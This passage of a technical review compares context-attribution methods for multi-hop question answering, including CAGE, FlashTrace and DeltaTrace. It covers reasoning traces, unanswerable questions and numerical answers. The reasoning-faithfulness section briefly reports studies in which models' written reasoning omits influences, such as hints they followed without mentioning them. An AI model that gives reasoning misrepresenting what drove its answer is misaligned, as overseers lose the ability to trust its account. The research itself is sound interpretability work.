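With planted evidence, a researcher knows which facts the question requires, but not which ones the model used or how much each mattered. Three of the four variable-tracking sets that Pan and colleagues used contain only one chain, so a model could treat every assignment in the text as part of that chain without following any links. In the arithmetic test, a model may depend much more on the sentence that asks the question than on the others, and a faithful method would then get a low coverage score. The distractors in that test are also so easy to recognize that a method could do well just by favouring sentences with some content.

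### Right facts, wrong answers

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) reports that scores can favour the planted chain even when the model answers wrongly. Aswal and Hudelot trained a 355-million-parameter diffusion language model on ProsQA. This kind of model starts with a blanked-out response and fills it in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. They extended integrated gradients to every layer and step, and each token's score measured how much the token favoured the correct answer over the incorrect one.

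The model chose the right category for 286 of 500 questions and the wrong one for 69. The researchers excluded the other 145, where it wrote about the wrong subject or named a category that wasn't an option. They then compared the gold chain's share of the positive credit with its share of the fact tokens. Its share of the credit was higher by 15.0 percentage points for right answers and 13.8 points for wrong ones. For right answers, random sets of facts of the same size received a share of the credit that averaged 2.0 points below their share of the tokens.

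Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model finds the right facts but goes wrong in how it uses them. They may be right, but there are other explanations. They define positive credit as support for the correct category, even when the model chose the other one. The result for wrong answers would then show that the right facts still favoured the right answer, not that they led to the wrong one. The last fact in the gold chain also names the correct category, and credit rose along the chain towards that fact, so word matching could produce some of the concentration.

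The paper describes its scores as hypotheses to check with interventions, and it tested only one small model. Still, the result matters for evaluation, because a test that rewards attribution scores for crediting the gold chain would give nearly the same marks whether or not the model had reasoned correctly.

### How reasoning text absorbs credit

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering. *Tracing the Evidence* points out that a word in the input can then affect the answer directly or through the written reasoning.

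Suppose the model in the running example writes, "Ilse Brandt composed *Velmara*, and she was born in Torne," and then answers "Torne". If we delete passages A and B but keep this sentence, the answer may be almost as likely as before, because the model can copy it from the sentence. If we delete the passages and have the model write its reasoning again, the probability of "Torne" may fall to 0.1. The first experiment measures the passages' direct effect on the answer, and the second measures their total effect.

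Most attribution methods keep the response fixed, so when they explain only the final answer, they measure something close to the direct effect. Low scores for the passages are then correct, but a user can't learn from them where the answer came from.

Pan and colleagues tested Qwen-3 8B on a variable-tracking question that it answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. When it wrote out its reasoning, the share of credit going to text it had generated rose from about 80% to over 90%. The recovery rate for the planted evidence fell from 26% to 9%, even though the ranking left out the generated text. This is a single example, and the paper is inconsistent about which method produced the recovery figures. It names relevance propagation in the main text and perturbation in the appendix.

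One solution is to explain the whole response instead of the final answer, as *DeltaTrace* does. Passage A then gets credit for making the words "Ilse Brandt" more likely. But if the model spends most of its reasoning ruling out other composers, the distractors about them could deserve more credit than passage A. CAGE and FlashTrace instead start from the answer and trace its credit back through the reasoning.

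### CAGE: adding up credit along every path

CAGE, the method introduced in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, works with any existing attribution method:

1. Score the effect of every earlier sentence, in the prompt or the response, on each generated sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero, then divide each generated sentence's incoming scores by their total so that they add up to 1.
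3. For each path from a prompt sentence to the answer, multiply the weights along the path, then add up the results.

Let W be the matrix of weights, with a row for each sentence being explained (the paper calls this matrix A). The third step is then

Y = W(I − W)⁻¹ = W + W² + W³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. W contains the direct influences, W² the influences through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can influence only later ones.

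Three nodes feed into the answer in this version of the running example: passage A, passage B and the reasoning sentence R. Suppose they have these weights:

| Text being explained | Passage A | Passage B | Sentence R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence R | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Passage A gets 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and passage B gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A method that measured only direct influence on the answer would give A a score of 0 and miss the first hop.

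The paper tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. On 500 questions from MoreHopQA, whose answers require an extra computed step, CAGE improved both the deletion area and MAS in every comparison. With perturbation on Qwen 3 8B, the deletion area fell from 0.305 to 0.230 (lower is better). The table shows results for the same model on the arithmetic problems.

| Attribution method | Coverage, direct only | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion area, direct only | Deletion area, CAGE |
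|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.406 | 0.399 | 0.223 | 0.218 |
| Context length probing | 0.423 | 0.446 | 0.161 | 0.158 |
| ReAGent | 0.250 | 0.436 | 0.202 | 0.149 |
| Perturbation | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

CAGE helped perturbation and ReAGent most. In this test, context length probing also removed sentences, but it measured the change in the model's whole next-token distribution. Integrated gradients had the best coverage even without CAGE, but this depended on the model. With Llama 3 8B, its coverage was only 0.160 without CAGE and 0.151 with it.

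### What CAGE assumes

CAGE assumes that influence adds up along paths, so it can't show that a reasoning sentence needed two passages jointly. Sentence R would have the same weights of 0.5 and 0.5 if the two passages had contributed independently.

Because CAGE makes every row add up to 1, it also always attributes the whole answer to the prompt. Suppose the model has memorized the answer, so removing passage A lowers the answer's probability by only 0.001 and removing passage B lowers it by only 0.003. If nothing else has an effect, CAGE turns these into weights of 0.25 and 0.75, which can't show that the model hardly used the input.

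Discarding negative scores loses information too. A passage that makes "Torne" less likely, perhaps by naming another composer's birthplace, gets the same zero as an irrelevant one. The paper discards them because negative weights can flip signs and cancel as they pass through several steps. In a test on 100 MoreHopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B and perturbation, the deletion area was 0.186 for standard CAGE, 0.212 without normalization, and 0.214 without normalization and with negative scores kept. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from normalizing the rows, although this slightly worsened the deletion area for attention × integrated gradients.

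*DeltaTrace* shows that a method can keep negative scores and still give totals that add up. The method runs the model on the original input and on a masked version, with the response fixed. It then works backwards through the network, replacing each slope with the actual change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input. When an operation multiplies two quantities that both changed, the method splits their joint effect equally. Applying this rule directly to the formula 0.1 + 0.8ab gives passages A and B 0.4 each, the same as their Shapley values. In a real network, the method applies the rule to many internal operations, so the final scores need not equal Shapley values.

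### FlashTrace: explaining many tokens at once

FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues introduced, builds on information flow routes (IFR). IFR looks at each vector y inside the network and the part z that came from a particular token, and computes

score = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values in y. The score is high if removing z would make the vector much smaller. A part that opposes y gets zero, so FlashTrace also discards negative influence.

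IFR has to repeat this calculation for every token it explains. FlashTrace first adds up the vectors for all the tokens in the response and explains the total. It can then calculate each source token's vector once and multiply it by the total attention from the response to that token. For a 5,000-token response, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for IFR.

FlashTrace traces credit through the reasoning in multiple passes. The first pass assigns credit for the answer. The next assigns credit for the reasoning tokens, weighted by the credit they received in the first. FlashTrace multiplies these new scores by the reasoning's share of the credit and adds them to the earlier ones. In the example above, the first pass gives 0 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.9 to the reasoning sentence. The second splits that 0.9 equally between A and B, so the totals are 0.45 and 0.55, as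 with CAGE.

CAGE and FlashTrace can give different scores when there are several reasoning steps. Suppose the model writes two sentences. The first names Ilse Brandt as the composer, and the second gives her birthplace as Torne. The answer depends only on the second sentence, which depends equally on passage B and the first sentence. The first sentence depends only on passage A. CAGE gives A and B 0.5 each. With one recursive pass, FlashTrace gives B 0.5 and A 0, because the other 0.5 is still assigned to the first sentence. A second pass would move it to A.

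Pan and colleagues used one recursive pass in their main experiments, but on MoreHopQA the input received most of the credit only after three passes. The extra passes didn't improve the area under the deletion curve, which was 0.127 with no recursion, 0.128 with one pass and 0.133 with three. These numbers don't support the paper's claim that recursion significantly improves faithfulness, though recursion may still help, since deletion curves can miss the first hop.

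In the earlier deletion tests, FlashTrace did better than IFR and perturbation on MoreHopQA. On MATH, a dataset of competition problems, it was only slightly ahead of IFR, at 0.348 compared with 0.354 (lower is better). A slower version that traced every reasoning token separately scored 0.116 on MoreHopQA, so adding the tokens together made FlashTrace somewhat less accurate. These figures can't be compared with CAGE's, because CAGE's tests deleted whole sentences.

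### Finding the evidence and predicting deletions

On HotpotQA, Pan and colleagues measured how well methods recovered the gold paragraphs, as well as the deletion area. *DeltaTrace* later evaluated the same methods on the released data with its stricter measure, which requires a method to find every marked sentence within 30% of the text. In the table, AttnLRP is a version of relevance propagation for transformers.

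| Method | Gold tokens recovered in top 10% | Questions with every marked sentence found | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | 38.4% | 75.0% | 0.033 |
| Context length probing | 33.5% | 64.6% | 0.101 |
| Perturbation | 32.9% | 35.4% | 0.133 |
| IFR | 26.8% | 85.4% | 0.074 |
| ReAGent | 22.2% | 35.4% | 0.145 |
| AttnLRP | 18.9% | 87.5% | 0.155 |

In the first column, IFR recovers less evidence than perturbation (26.8% compared with 32.9%), but its deletion area is much better (0.074 compared with 0.133). The other five methods are in the same order in both columns, so the rankings differ only in IFR's position.

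The most likely explanation is that IFR gives high scores to words in the question. Those words would take up places in its top 10% without counting as evidence, but deleting them could still make the response much less likely, which would improve the deletion area. *DeltaTrace* measured recovery only within the passages, where IFR found every marked sentence for 41 of 48 questions and perturbation did so for 17.

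That comparison also changed the unit and the share of text selected, but a variable-tracking task gives a cleaner one. Both papers measured token recovery with a 10% limit on the version with three chains:

| Method | Pan and colleagues | *DeltaTrace*, passages only |
|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | 69.8% | 72.4% |
| AttnLRP | 21.2% | 83.4% |
| IFR | 13.6% | 81.2% |
| Perturbation | 6.0% | 26.7% |

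Excluding the question and instructions could explain such large increases for IFR and AttnLRP, although other implementation details may also have changed. The second column also weakens the case for recursion, because two methods without it recover more evidence than FlashTrace does. FlashTrace's large lead in the first column had suggested that such methods couldn't trace an answer back through the reasoning text to the evidence.

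The methods also divide the text differently, which could contribute to their disagreement on HotpotQA. For long inputs, Pan and colleagues ran perturbation on whole sentences and gave every token in a sentence the same score. If the sentence is in a gold paragraph, even words such as "the" count as recovered evidence. IFR scores tokens individually, so it can pick out names and dates from many sentences. Deleting those words first may damage the response sooner than deleting a few complete sentences.

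Recovery also has a ceiling because it counts only the top 10% of tokens. The HotpotQA inputs had about 1,024 tokens, so the top 10% is about 102. If the two gold paragraphs had 250 tokens in total, even a perfect method could recover only 41% of them. The difference of six percentage points between IFR and perturbation might also be partly chance, because the sample is small. The paper reports 66 questions, but the released data contain 48.

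Some disagreement remains even when recovery is measured differently. AttnLRP found every marked sentence for more questions than any other method in the table, but it had the worst deletion area. Adding up token scores within a sentence may average out noise that matters when the test deletes individual tokens. The pattern was similar but milder on the arithmetic problems, where integrated gradients without CAGE had much better coverage than perturbation but a slightly worse deletion area.

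One might blame such disagreements on gold evidence that the model didn't use. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also occur with random numbers that the model could only have read in the input. RULER's multi-query task hides many such numbers and asks for several of them. DeltaTrace found more of the evidence than FlashTrace did, but had a worse deletion area:

| Numbers requested | Evidence recovered: DeltaTrace, FlashTrace | Deletion area: DeltaTrace, FlashTrace |
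|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.2%, 46.3% | 0.072, 0.068 |
| 4 | 47.2%, 39.6% | 0.145, 0.113 |
| 8 | 13.6%, 7.7% | 0.429, 0.352 |

The same thing happened with a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. The comparison is imperfect because FlashTrace used three recursive passes for recovery and one for deletion. But the two measures test different things even when the labels are right. Recovery measures whether a method finds all the planted sentences, while a method scores well on deletion area by ranking first the tokens whose removal does the most damage. Those tokens may include the part of the question that specifies which numbers to find.

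### Does written reasoning reflect the computation?

CAGE and FlashTrace both send credit through the reasoning text, so it matters whether the answer depends on that text. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested whether it does on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They edited the gold passages so that the correct answer changed, and had each model write its reasoning from one version. They gave it the other version and asked for an answer. In one set-up, the model continued directly from its stored reasoning. In the other, it received a new request containing the reasoning followed by the passages.

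The table shows results for HotpotQA with only the gold passages. The accuracy gain is measured when the reasoning and passages agree. Each cell gives the result for continuing, followed by the result for the new request.

| Model | Accuracy gained from the reasoning | Answers that follow the passages in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7, 4.7 points | 24.0%, 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 5.2, 8.3 points | 13.6%, 74.2% |
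| Qwen3-14B | 6.6, 3.7 points | 14.1%, 60.1% |

When the models continued from their reasoning, they usually repeated its outdated conclusion even though the passages contradicted it. Attribution methods therefore correctly give the reasoning text much of the direct credit in this set-up. Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. Removing the reasoning changed 44.8% of Qwen3-4B's HotpotQA answers, while removing all the passages once the model had written its reasoning changed only 24.0%.

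The first column also shows a limit of removal tests. Deleting the reasoning lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both set-ups, even though how the models resolved conflicts differed greatly between the two. For two of the three models, most of that difference came from whether the passages or the reasoning appeared last. Attribution scores computed in one set-up may therefore not apply in the other, even with the same model, passages and reasoning.

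These experiments show that the final answer depends on the conclusion of the written reasoning. For two Qwen models, keeping only the last line of the reasoning preserved nearly all of the accuracy. But the experiments don't show that the reasoning correctly describes how the model reached that conclusion. The model might recall "Torne" from training and then write a sentence citing passages A and B, as with post-rationalized citations.

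There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) notes that it may omit or distort information that influenced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and others in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. It also cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. That need varies across multi-hop questions, since a model may need written steps for a four-hop chain but not for a two-hop question it can answer from memory.

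A more direct check is to change whatever the model describes as decisive in its reasoning and see whether it then behaves as that reasoning implies. *Position* (2026) describes a test of this kind. If the model writes that it identified the composer from passage A, editing that passage to name Marta Kell should change the answer to her birthplace. The model has to write its reasoning again after the edit, or it could just repeat the old conclusion.

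CAGE and FlashTrace don't require the reasoning to be truthful, because they measure influence without interpreting the words. The network's internal state at the word "Brandt" can contain information that the word doesn't express, such as a birthplace the model has already looked up. A path from the answer through "Brandt" to passage A therefore suggests that information from A passed through that point in the text, but it doesn't show that the model used the information the way the sentence containing "Brandt" describes.

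## Unanswerable questions and questions with numerical answers

Most of the tests so far assume that the input states the answer somewhere, so a good attribution method can highlight it. This assumption fails for unanswerable questions, because a needed fact is missing, and for questions such as "how many more?", because the reader has to compute the answer.

### How datasets make questions unanswerable

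*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD's questions about single passages. Crowd workers wrote each one to be relevant to a paragraph that contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is the plausible wrong answer. When models and people gave wrong answers to unanswerable questions, about half of those answers exactly matched the plausible one.

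The main source of unanswerable multi-hop questions is the companion version of MuSiQue. Trivedi and colleagues picked one sub-question at random and made sure that its answer did not appear in any of the 20 paragraphs. One of the researchers judged 50 examples without relying on the labels, and these judgments matched the labels in 45 cases.

This rule can remove more than one passage. If the chosen sub-question in the running example is who composed *Velmara*, no paragraph may contain the name Ilse Brandt, which rules out passages A and B. If the sub-question is where Brandt was born, the rule removes only passage B. The rule has the advantage of also removing copies of the missing fact, but the two versions of a question can differ by several passages, so a change in the model's response may not show which passage mattered.

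### Explaining a refusal by removal

Suppose we remove only passage A from the running example, and the model declines to answer, replying that the passages don't include the name of *Velmara*'s composer. Let the probability of declining be 0.05 when passages A and B are both present and 0.8 otherwise.

| Change to the input without passage A | Probability of "Torne" | Probability of declining |
|---|---|---|
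| None | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Delete passage B | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Delete any distractor | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Delete every passage | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Add passage A | 0.9 | 0.05 |

When a model declines to answer because passage A is missing from the input, the leave-one-out scores, Shapley values, interaction terms and surrogate model weights are all zero. These methods compare versions of the input with parts removed, and none of those versions contains passage A. The zeros are correct, but a user can't learn from them why the model declined.

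Some methods would produce nonzero scores even when the model refuses to answer. Attention weights add up to 1 whatever the model writes, and relevance propagation always assigns all of its credit to something. These scores could be meaningful if they point to the question or to an instruction such as "say so if the passages don't contain the answer". Deleting that instruction might well make the model guess instead of refusing. A removal method could also detect this effect, but only if the instruction is one of the parts it scores.

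Real models are probably more sensitive to the passages than this one. Suppose passage B makes the model more likely to guess, so that with B present it declines with probability 0.6 and answers "Torne" with probability 0.3. Without B, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05. Passage B's leave-one-out score is then −0.3 if we explain the refusal and +0.25 if we explain the rejected answer, "Torne". Both scores are right, since the first shows that passage B made the model less likely to decline and the second shows that it supported the answer the model rejected.

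Explaining the rejected answer requires knowing what that answer was. SQuAD 2.0 includes a plausible wrong answer that could be used. For MuSiQue, the correct answer to the answerable version of the question could be used.

Refusals can be worded in many ways, which causes another difficulty. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline when they should, uses a language model to judge each response. Its judge counts "I don't know", other expressions of uncertainty, and responses that point out a problem with the question as refusals. But most attribution methods measure the probability of the exact words the model wrote. If deleting a distractor changes the likely response from "I can't tell" to "The passages don't say", the distractor gets a high score even though the model declines either way. It would be better to sample several responses to each version of the input and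 measure how often the judge counts them as refusals.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) uses the difference between a model's average internal states on answerable and unanswerable questions to find a direction that distinguishes them. Pushing the states along this direction made the model abstain. Attribution scores could also explain how far the states lie along this direction, which would avoid dependence on wording, but a missing passage would still receive no credit.

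### What counts as evidence for a refusal

Comparing attribution scores with gold evidence requires marked text, but when a question is unanswerable, no single passage establishes that the fact is missing. To confirm that the input does not identify the composer of *Velmara*, a reader has to check all of it. If annotators mark the whole input as evidence, every ranking of the passages is equally good. If they mark no passages, precision is zero for any selection and recall is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

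Evaluations have mostly avoided the problem. For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues score the answerable and unanswerable versions of each question together. A model gets nothing if it misjudges whether either version is answerable. Otherwise, it gets its score for finding the supporting passages in the answerable version. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024), a benchmark for answering questions about long documents with evidence, searches each response for phrases that indicate a refusal. If it finds one, it deletes any evidence the model cited.

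Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, used SQuAD 2.0 but selected 350 questions whose answers were guaranteed to appear in the passage. Their method, MACS, takes the largest weight that any attention head gives an input token in each layer, then multiplies these weights across the layers, so a token scores highly only if it receives strong attention throughout the network. With Llama 3.1-8B, MACS found the answer's tokens with an average precision of 0.601, compared with 0.565 for AttnLRP and 0.113 for random scores.

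This selection was reasonable for their purpose, because their measure needs at least one correct token and they set the result to zero if the input contains none. But it left out the unanswerable questions, which distinguish SQuAD 2.0 from the original dataset and make up half of its development set. They also report the result from whichever step of generating the response best matched the known answer. An unanswerable question has no known answer in the passage, so there would be no way to choose the step.

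Some unanswerable questions have a sentence that would help explain a refusal to answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues describe a paragraph that gives the sea-level rise projected in the Third Assessment Report, while the question asks about the Fourth. An annotator could mark that sentence as a near miss. Near misses may be common, since 65 of the 100 questions in their sample involved a swapped name or number, an antonym, a negation, or a condition that excluded the one in the text. But another 24 asked for something the paragraph did not imply, and 7 were answerable.

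For multi-hop questions, it may be more useful to name the missing step. One system that Trivedi and colleagues tested splits a question into sub-questions, answers them in turn, and classifies the input as sufficient only if it can answer each one. In the running example, such a system could report that it found no composer for *Velmara*, so a user would know what to look for. This would explain why a system that works through separate sub-questions declined to answer, but for a model that answers in one go, the failed sub-question would be only a hypothesis about the reason.

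### Adding the missing passage

Adding passage A raises the probability of "Torne" from 0.1 to 0.9. This increase of 0.8 equals passage A's leave-one-out score on the complete input, because both compare the same two inputs. Unlike leave-one-out, an addition test can also score passages that the model never received. A researcher could take candidates from a search engine, add each one separately, and see which ones lead the model to answer instead of refusing.

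Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Adding an irrelevant passage of the same length would show whether extra text alone changes the response. Adding a false version of passage A that names Marta Kell as the composer would show whether the answer changes to her birthplace, as in the editing tests.

Adding passages has the same difficulty with joint effects as removing them. If passages A and B are both missing, adding either one alone leaves the model unable to answer, so the test would have to add candidates in pairs.

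Pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions could also help evaluate attribution scores. One would score the passages in the answerable version, using the difference between the log-probabilities of "Torne" and of declining. The passage missing from the unanswerable version should score highly. This is still a removal test, so leave-one-out scores would have an advantage. But it tests a change that matters to users, from an answer to a refusal, and the dataset specifies which passage to remove.

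Such tests require models to decline to answer unanswerable questions, which they often fail to do. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, studied this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. The researchers deleted one example at a time, so each damaged puzzle differed from its original only in that example.

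The example to delete was chosen by counting the questions that needed a word found only in that example. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti*, meaning "is", and two questions need it. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one example whose deletion made a question unanswerable. Three leading models rarely abstained after such deletions, even when explicitly instructed to, and they often still answered correctly.

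These correct answers don't prove that the models ignored the examples. A related word elsewhere in the puzzle may have revealed the missing one, and the models may have known the language or seen the published puzzle in training. For these reasons, Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that their count is an approximation. They suggest using the same approach on multi-hop questions with marked evidence, but warn that deletions become hard to interpret when a model already knows the facts.

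Their simple word count would also need changing. In the running example, it would correctly flag passage A as the only one containing "Velmara" and passage B as the only one containing "Torne". But if just one distractor contained "composer", the count would flag that distractor too.

Attribution scores are unlikely to show whether an answer that stays the same after part of the input is deleted came from memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) used the scores to classify parts of the input by whether the model's knowledge came from the input or from training. For both models tested, every method had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

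*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models show signs of recognizing unanswerable questions but often fail to abstain in their final answers. If a model writes in its reasoning that no passage names the composer but still answers "Torne", attribution scores for "Torne" would explain the guess but not why the model answered instead of abstaining.

No published experiment appears to test attribution scores for refusals on multi-hop questions. The closest is a small one in *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)* (2022), which applied integrated gradients to a BERT model that labelled questions answerable or unanswerable. The researchers examined five examples per class. Full stops and commas were often among the most important tokens for "answerable", as were question marks and dashes for "unanswerable". When the researchers swapped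 the characters, the model became less confident on many examples and misclassified some.

The swap gives some evidence that these implausible scores were faithful, and it shows why human judgement would be a poor guide here. But five examples per class are very few, and a classifier that outputs one of two labels avoids the problem of wording. The experiment also didn't test whether the scores could help identify a missing fact.

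### Answers that appear in no passage

DROP (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is the standard dataset for questions that require simple calculations on text. It contains 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, mainly football reports and history articles with many numbers. Crowd workers could submit a question only if an older reading model failed to answer it. Numbers make up 66.1% of the answers. The researchers sorted 350 of the questions by the operations they require, and a question could require more than one.

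| Operation | Share of questions | Example | Answer stated in the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 28.8% | How far did a painting's price exceed its estimate? | No |
| Comparison | 18.2% | Did Charles travel first to Castile or Barcelona? | Yes |
| Counting | 16.5% | Which kicker kicked the most field goals? | Yes |
| Addition | 11.7% | What was the date of an event "the next day"? | No |

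Each DROP question concerns a single passage, so these questions are not multi-hop in the sense used here, but they often require combining facts. Dua and colleagues marked the stretches of text needed to answer the same 350 questions and found an average of 2.18 per question. They don't describe doing this for the rest of the dataset.

Schnitzler and colleagues wrote 97 templates to add a final step to MoreHopQA's two-hop questions. The step is an arithmetic, common-sense or symbolic operation, such as finding the last letter of a name. Of the 1,118 questions that people checked, 663 have a number as the answer and 216 have a date. The added step doesn't need another passage, so the two original supporting passages are still the correct gold evidence.

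Suppose that Torne has 12 bridges according to passage C, and Hale has 7 according to passage D. The question is how many more bridges Torne has than Hale. The answer, 5, appears in neither passage, so any measure that depends on finding the answer in the input fails. TokenShapley gives positive scores only to input tokens identical to the answer, so it would give none here. The precision measure that Lan and colleagues used would be zero for every method.

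The result could be worse if a distractor mentioned an opera in 5 acts. Lan and colleagues count every input token that matches an answer token as correct, so this irrelevant "5" would be the only token counted as correct. A method that ranked it first would get a perfect score, while one that credited 12 and 7 would do badly. Evaluations of computed answers therefore need labels for the numbers used in the calculation.

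Even those labels require care, because the question sometimes supplies one of the numbers. DROP's question about the painting asks how far the price exceeded "the 12 million dollar estimation", and the passage also gives the estimate. A model can take the estimate from the question and only the price, $16.3 million, from the passage. Removing the estimate from the passage may then have no effect, for the same reason that removing passage A has no effect when the input contains a copy of it.

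When a question requires subtracting a 7 in one passage from a 12 in another, changing either number is a particularly good test. Changing the 12 to 9 should change the answer from 5 to 2, and so should changing the 7 to 10. A model is unlikely to produce the right new number by luck, so success on both edits is good evidence that it uses both passages.

Other calculations can give the same answer after a passage is edited. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* quotes a MoreHopQA question about the number of letters between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. The director is Martha Coolidge, so the answer is 4. Replacing "Martha" with "Robert", or any other six-letter name, would leave the answer at 4. The replacement name in an editing test has to be a different length, or the test will wrongly suggest that the model doesn't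 need the passage.

### Comparisons, thresholds and guessing

Now suppose the question is which town has more bridges. Changing Torne's 12 to 9 doesn't change the answer, because 9 is still more than 7. The answer should change only if Torne's number falls below 7 or Hale's rises above 12. If a program replaced the 12 with a random whole number from 1 to 20, the right answer would become Hale only 30% of the time. With the other edits, even a model that compares the numbers perfectly would look as if it didn't use passage C.

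A better test uses two edits that cross the threshold, changing the 12 to 6 in one version and the 7 to 13 in another. The answer should be "Hale" in both versions. A model that uses only passage C would answer the second version incorrectly.

Guessing also limits the drop in probability that a removal test can measure. Suppose a model answers "Torne" with probability 0.95 when it has both passages and guesses evenly when it has neither. If removal reduces it to a guess, the probability drops by at most 0.45, compared with 0.8 in the original running example. The difference is larger on the log scale, where the drops are 0.64 and 2.20. Averaging drops over a dataset therefore gives comparison questions less weight, even when the model depends on the passages just as much.

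Counting wrong answers has a similar limit. If a model needs both passages for every comparison question but guesses right half the time when one is deleted, only 50% of its correct answers become wrong. This may partly explain the low rates that Tao and colleagues found when they deleted gold evidence from HotpotQA, which includes comparison questions. For questions with two options, doubling the observed rate would correct for random guessing.

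Guesses after a deletion are often not random, though. A model that knows only that Torne has 12 bridges may favour Torne, because 12 is a fairly large number or because no other town's bridges appear in the input. Suppose it behaves like this:

| Passages present | Probability of "Torne" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| C only (Torne has 12) | 0.80 |
| D only (Hale has 7) | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.95 |

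Passage C's leave-one-out score is 0.75 and passage D's is 0.15. Their Shapley values are 0.525 and −0.075, so passage D gets a negative score although the comparison needs the numbers from both passages. The score is correct, because passage D on its own makes the model favour Hale. But a user could easily conclude that the model did not use D or that D misled it. The interaction term of 0.45 shows that the passages have a joint effect, which their separate scores do not show.

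### Counting over many passages

Counting questions can depend on many passages at once. Suppose ten passages each name a different opera by Ilse Brandt, and the question asks how many operas they name. The model answers "ten" with probability 0.9 when it has all ten passages. If any are missing, it gives a smaller number, and the probability of "ten" falls to 0.1.

Each passage's leave-one-out score is 0.8, so the scores add up to 8, ten times the actual gain of 0.8. The Shapley values are 0.08 each. A surrogate model fitted to random removals would probably miss the effect. If each passage is kept with probability one half, all ten are present in one of 1,024 runs on average. With 32 runs, there is about a 3% chance that the probability of "ten" changes in any of them. Even with unlimited runs, the best linear fit has an R² of about 0.01.

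Methods designed for interactions don't solve this. SPEX, which finds groups of input parts that matter together, relies on only a few terms being large. Here there are 1,023 equally small terms besides the constant, one for each possible group of passages. Kang and colleagues also set up SPEX for groups of roughly five parts or fewer.

The difficulty disappears if one explains the number the model gives instead of the probability of the word "ten". Each passage then adds 1 to the count regardless of which others are present, so every leave-one-out score and Shapley value is 1, and a linear formula gives the count exactly. This works only if the model counts reliably and gives a number for every version of the input.

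The answer to a question about the most or the fewest depends on counts, and it changes only when a count crosses a threshold. In the shortened passage that Dua and colleagues give for their field-goal question, John Kasay kicks three field goals and Matt Prater kicks one. Deleting any one of Kasay's still leaves him ahead two to one, so all three could have leave-one-out scores near zero. Deleting two would produce a tie. The three field goals behave like copies of a fact, although they are separate events and a search for repeated text would not group them.

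### Experiments on quantity questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 100 DROP examples with the same small Llama model they used for HotpotQA. They treated each word as one input part, whereas the HotpotQA test used sentences. The table gives each method's R² on new random masks.

| Words in passage | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
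| 64–127 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 |

SPEX did best at every length, though its lead over the best single-word method fell from 0.29 for the shortest passages to 0.04 and 0.07 for the two longest groups. For the shortest passages, a method that scores every pair of words came close, at 0.53. SPEX also chose the words whose removal changed the output most for the shortest passages, and it beat the single-word methods on this measure for longer ones.

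For inputs with 32 to 63 parts, SPEX's lead was more than twice as large on DROP as on HotpotQA. This difference may not be due to arithmetic, because the parts were words in DROP and sentences in HotpotQA, and words depend more on their neighbours. Masking half of "43-yard field goal" can destroy the meaning of the rest, whatever the question asks. The results show that words had joint effects, but they don't show that SPEX found the two numbers in a subtraction. Kang and colleagues compared SPEX's groups with human annotations only on HotpotQA, and they didn't separate the DROP results by type of question.

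Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on DROP passages of 256 to 512 words with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method predicted the model's output better than a linear formula did, and found words whose removal had a larger effect. These results support measuring interactions on such questions, but this test also didn't check which words the calculation needed.

*Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used integrated gradients to score how important each word was to each layer of BERT. For "how much" and "how many" questions, other numbers in the passage scored highly in the later layers, yet BERT still answered correctly.

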